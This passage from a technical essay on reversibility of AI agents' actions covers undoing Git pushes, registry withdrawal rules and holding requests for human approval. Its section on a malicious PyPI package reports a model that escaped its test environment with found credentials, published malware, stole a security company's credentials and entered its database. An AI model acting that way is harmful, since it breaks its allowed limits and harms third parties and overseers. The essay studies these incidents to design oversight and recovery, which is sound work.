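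Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. They put 333 in the lowest class, for tools that only read. Of the other 203, only 31 are in the class for tools whose effects can be reversed exactly, and 115 are in the highest class, which includes any deliberate disclosure to outsiders. They drafted these labels with AI assistance, so the counts are rough. When one author reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were in a higher class. The review was not independent, but it gives no reason to think the drafts understate how much agents can undo.

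Revoking the agent's token is a sensible first response to an incident, but it also removes access the operator may need to repair the session's changes. The operator should have another account with the necessary rights before revoking the token.

#### The old value

This is the weakest premise, because a record can contain the old value. The captures of the push in step C and of the update to task 311 in step E both contain it, the second only because the script happened to read the task first.

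If a script doesn't read the current state before changing it, the proxy could. It would hold the PATCH, send a GET to the same address, store the response and then forward the PATCH. For this kind of capture, Waghmare and Sufi's specification requires the operator to declare what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. The system must confirm the capture before the call goes ahead, and if the capture fails, the call returns to its stricter class. In a replay of recorded agent runs, 15 of 59 file appends met the conditions, and all 15 restored exactly. These were simulated captures of private files, so the result doesn't show how well the method works with remote services.

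Over a network, the method has several costs:

- It adds a read for every write, and the credential has to permit the read.
- Someone else may change the record between the GET and the PATCH, unless the service supports a check such as an ETag.
- The log collects data that the agent never asked for, including other people's.
- Some writes have no matching read. No GET request returns the state of the world before an email.

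Sending a GET request before a DELETE request saves a record's visible fields, but if the record is re-created, the service will usually give it a new number. Old links to it then break, and its comments and history may be gone.

Undoing a change can leave small differences even when the old value is available. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent's tool created a table with automatically numbered rows in a SQLite database. Dropping the table left behind an empty internal table that hadn't existed before. In another test, the documented way to undo a Git commit didn't restore the markers of a merge that had been in progress. Someone has to decide whether such differences are acceptable, though most people would accept these two.

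The objection therefore holds for most ordinary updates, because an operator who plans ahead can keep the old value. The premise then applies mainly to default logs and to writes that create, delete or send something.

#### Readers and later writers

Some changes can be undone by an exact inverse operation before any person or program sees them. Suppose the script in step E had closed task 340 on a private API and reopened it a second later, unseen. Everything would be as it was except for two lines in the task's history, and it would be pedantic not to call that a reversal.

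An operator can't confirm from a request capture that nobody else saw the change, because the capture contains only what the agent sent and received, and other people's reads reach the service by other routes. Any trace of those reads would be in the service's own access log, which the operator often can't see.

Undoing an agent's change can do more damage if other people have made changes since, because a careless restoration can erase their work. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file, in 48 trials. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file brought back the starting text, but it also deleted a colleague's later changes in both scenarios that had them. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current one, kept the colleague's work if it was in a separate paragraph. If the edits overlapped, a person had to decide what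 to keep. In the database version, dropping the agent's table also removed a row that someone else had added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check that compared only those two states would have reported success.

Sometimes the log can record a change in a form that can still be undone after later writes. Gray notes that additions and subtractions give the same total in any order. If an agent wrongly added 50 to a stock count, subtracting 50 corrects it even if ten sales have happened since, while writing back the old number would lose those sales. This trick doesn't help with text, and Gray adds that nobody knew how far it would generalise.

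When others have acted on a change, compensation must also cover what they did. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* describes the compensating actions as derived from the original transaction and the transactions that depended on it. Databases avoid most of this problem by hiding a transaction's updates until it commits. Public registries and trackers show a change to everyone immediately, and the agent's operator receives no list of who used it. Gray cites work showing that, even within a single system, a full record of which transaction depended on which grows exponentially.

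For the same reason, nobody can fully classify an outbound effect in advance. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives each type of action a reversibility class and calculates a ratio for a whole task, which it treats as known before the task starts. This is useful for planning, but the class of a single action can change within days, as it does under the withdrawal rules of package registries.

### What services let their users withdraw

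#### Branches and issues

An operator can reverse a Git push almost exactly. To undo step C, the operator can push the old commit, `3f9c1e`, back to `fix-login`. This push drops a commit, so it needs a force option. The safest is `--force-with-lease`, which moves the branch only if it still points to the commit the operator expects, here `a81b07`. This protects any work a colleague has pushed in the meantime. The server may still refuse, since many projects forbid forced pushes to important branches.

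The branch is then back where it was, but `a81b07` still exists. Git servers normally keep commits that no branch uses until a later clean-up. On GitHub, people may still be able to open such a commit at its own address, and copies survive in forks, clones and pull requests. This helps if the agent itself force-pushed and dropped a colleague's commits, because the capture has the old identifier and the server or the colleague's clone probably still has the content. If the agent pushed a password, moving the branch back doesn't hide it, so the operator has to change the password. The test server from the example also keeps running the new commit until somebody deploys the old one.

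If the session's account can't delete issues, the operator can compensate for the duplicate in step B by closing issue 2072 and adding a note that points to 2071. A maintainer could delete the duplicate completely, but the tracker may already have emailed its text to everyone who follows the project. Whether those emails make the action irreversible depends on a convention. Waghmare and Sufi put the deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in their highest class, even if someone can delete the stored message. If a notification is only incidental to a change, they classify the change by whether its own state is recoverable. A notification about a duplicate wastes a minute of each reader's time, but if the issue had contained a customer's personal data, the incidental emails would be the main harm.

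#### Package registries

Step D falls under npm's unpublish policy. The owner of a new package can unpublish it within 72 hours if no other package in the public registry depends on it. After that, the package must have no dependents, fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, and a single owner. In npm (2020), the company explained that it took these criteria from its support team's manual decisions and that, in its experience, 300 downloads was the right threshold for safely automating removal.

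These conditions roughly measure whether other people have come to rely on the package. The operator's capture contains none of the three numbers. A publication that is removable on Monday can also become permanent by Friday without the agent doing anything in between.

Unpublishing doesn't restore the earlier state either. Nobody can ever publish a different `shop-tools` 1.4.2, so the corrected package needs a new version number. If the operator unpublishes every version, npm accepts no new one for 24 hours. Unpublishing is also permanent, so removing the wrong version is a second irreversible change. If a package doesn't qualify for unpublishing, npm recommends deprecating it, which leaves it available with a warning.

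Since 2015, PyPI has let authors delete their files but not replace them. Stufft (2015), in *Closing the Delete File + Re-upload File Loophole*, announced that the registry would refuse any previously used file name. A Python Enhancement Proposal would allow deletion only within 72 hours of upload or for pre-release versions.

PyPI also offers yanking as a non-destructive alternative. Installers ignore a yanked release unless it is the only one that matches a request for an exact version. The Python Packaging User Guide's *File Yanking* explains that yanking is meant to stop a person from installing the file now, as if it had been deleted, while still letting a computer install it when following an older instruction. The owner can later cancel the yank. Similarly, when a version is yanked on crates.io, the registry for the Rust language, new projects stop selecting it, but projects whose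 lock file already names it can still download it.

| Withdrawal | Do new users get the version? | Do projects already fixed to it? | Can the owner cancel the withdrawal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm, unpublish | No | No | No |
| npm, deprecate | Yes, with a warning | Yes, with a warning | Yes |
| PyPI, delete | No | No | No |
| PyPI, yank | Only by asking for that exact version | Yes | Yes |
| crates.io, yank | No | Yes | Yes |

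None of these withdrawals removes a copy that someone has already installed. The gentler ones deliberately keep serving the file to the people most likely to be running it, which is appropriate for a version with an ordinary bug but not for a malicious one.

Registries have good reasons to restrict deletion. OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source software security, warns that if a registry allows an established package to be deleted, a stranger could publish a malicious one under the same name. Removing a package can also break software that depends on it. A withdrawal is therefore an outbound effect too, and an operator who rushes to clean up after an agent can do more harm than the agent did.

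### The malicious package on PyPI

Claude Mythos 5's upload to PyPI, an incident from Anthropic's July review, shows how much remains after a quick withdrawal. According to Anthropic's fuller September account, the model reached the real internet around its 30th action, using credentials it had found during the exercise. A document in the exercise indicated that someone at the fictional target company regularly installed a Python package that didn't exist on PyPI. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the target to install it.

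Registering an account took most of the session. PyPI required an email address, and the email providers the model tried required a phone number. The model looked for free numbers, then for money, including cryptocurrency, to buy one. It then found a disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. Between roughly its 1,395th and 1,450th actions, it published three versions of the package.

Fifteen real systems soon installed and ran the package. One belonged to a security company whose scanner automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. The model's code sent that company's credentials to a collection point the model had set up, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. PyPI's security systems removed the package within about an hour. The model was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out after 1,881 actions.

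The removal worked as well as anyone could expect and stopped further downloads, but it had no effect on the 15 machines that had already run the code, the stolen credentials, or what the model had read in the database. Luck limited the damage. In September, Anthropic said it believed all 15 systems were security vendors' scanners, which deliberately install unknown packages in isolated environments, so most of them could probably discard the environment and start again.

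Other packages reach many more machines in the same time. PyPI (2026), in an incident report on malicious versions of two real packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx, says that LiteLLM is installed 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute, and that 40 to 50% of these installs take the newest version. The malicious LiteLLM release was first reported 1 hour and 19 minutes after its upload and was available for 2 hours and 32 minutes. At the average rate, LiteLLM would be installed roughly 250,000 times in that time, and perhaps 100,000 or more of those installs would ask for the newest version.

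#### What a perfect log would have added

Suppose a proxy had captured every request in the Mythos 5 session, including those sent over the route that nobody knew was open. The operator would have had four useful things:

- The uploads would contain the package's name, the account, the files and their hashes. PyPI and security companies could use the hashes to search for other copies.
- The code in those files would show what it collected and where it sent it, so a warning to affected companies could be specific.
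- The data that the model fetched from its collection point would include the stolen credentials. The operator could identify the security company and tell it which ones to revoke.
- The requests to the company's database would show which records the model had read.

The main benefit of an alert on the first upload would have been speed. It could have reached someone within minutes, whereas Anthropic found the upload only in its July review. The model started collecting credentials around its 1,456th action, so a person who was watching and reacted quickly might have stopped the session before the model entered the database.

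Even this log would not list everyone at risk. The machines fetched the package from PyPI, so their downloads appear in PyPI's records, not the operator's. A machine that ran the code but couldn't reach the collection point would be missing from the capture.

The log also would not bring back the uploaded data. The standard advice for a machine that has run a malicious package doesn't depend on how well the upload was recorded. An advisory on a different package in OSV (2026), a public database of software vulnerabilities, tells users to treat the computer as fully compromised and to change every secret on it from another computer. It adds that removing the package may not remove everything the package installed.

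Revoking a credential comes closest to reversing the change in this case, because the thief still has the password but can no longer use it. No later action makes the company's data useless to someone who has read it. The reader here was a model in a test, so Anthropic could in principle find and destroy the copies, but the company would have to trust Anthropic that it had done so.

### Holding a request before it leaves

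Only stopping the upload before it reached PyPI would have spared the 15 systems. The proxy could have held the upload for a person to review, and that person could have refused it. A refusal prevents the change to the remote system, so there is nothing to reverse. Once the person approves a request, its effects are as hard to undo as they would have been without the delay.

Gray recommended the same treatment for real actions, which "may be deferred but not undone". In his design, the system first logs a real action and carries it out only when the transaction commits. Each deferred action has a name or number, so the system can discard duplicates if it has to restart halfway through. A harness could likewise log an agent's intended uploads and messages during the session and send them at the end if the operator approves.

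How much a delay slows the agent depends on how much it needs the reply. Elnozahy and colleagues measure how long a message to the outside world waits before release and how much the system slows down as a result. An agent that opens an issue may need the issue number for its next commit message, in which case it can't continue until someone approves the request. Gray's deferral works best for actions whose results the rest of the transaction doesn't use.

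Holding a request can also cause the errors it is meant to prevent. In step B, the script gave up after 30 seconds and sent the issue again. If a proxy held the first request for two minutes, the time Tracekit Box gives a person to approve a new host, it would have two copies of the issue in its queue. The proxy has to be designed to compare the request bodies and present both for approval together.

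The main drawback is the demand on people's attention. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and counted how often different policies would have required approval. One policy requires it for any call that could send data out of a session that has already read data, unless the destination is on an approved list, and for other calls in the higher classes. In 1,209 harmless runs, this policy would have required 1,904 approvals, or about 1.6 per run. At that rate, a thousand such sessions a day would take 26 person-hours of approvals if each decision took a minute.

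In return, this policy would have required approval before the harmful action in all 29 of the successful attacks that the researchers could link to a particular action. A simpler policy that distinguishes only reads from writes would have required approval 1,895 times in the harmless runs, and before the harmful action in 18 of the 29 attacks. The first policy covers the other 11 because it treats fetching a web page as a possible way to leak data. The runs were recordings, so nobody answered these requests, and the study measures only how often a person would have had the chance to refuse. People who approve dozens of harmless requests a day may well approve the harmful one too.

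Operators can review fewer writes by holding only those that are hard to withdraw. In the example session, these include the package upload in step D and, if the project has many followers, the new issue in step B. The push to `fix-login` could go straight through, because the capture contains the old commit and a forced push can restore the branch. The task updates in step E could also go through if the proxy saves each task's state first. The operator would then have two or three decisions to make for the session's seven writes.

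A person deciding whether to approve a held request needs to see its content, so holding requests based only on their host is of little use when the agent also reads from that host. Even with the request decrypted and the package unpacked, the person may not spot malicious code in a few minutes.

Recipients can also wait before installing a new package. PyPI recommends dependency cooldowns, which make an installer ignore any release until it is a certain number of days old. During that time, researchers can find a malicious version and the registry can remove it. A cooldown of a few days would have protected ordinary users from the Mythos 5 package, which was online for about an hour. It would not have helped the scanners, which are meant to install new packages as soon as they appear.
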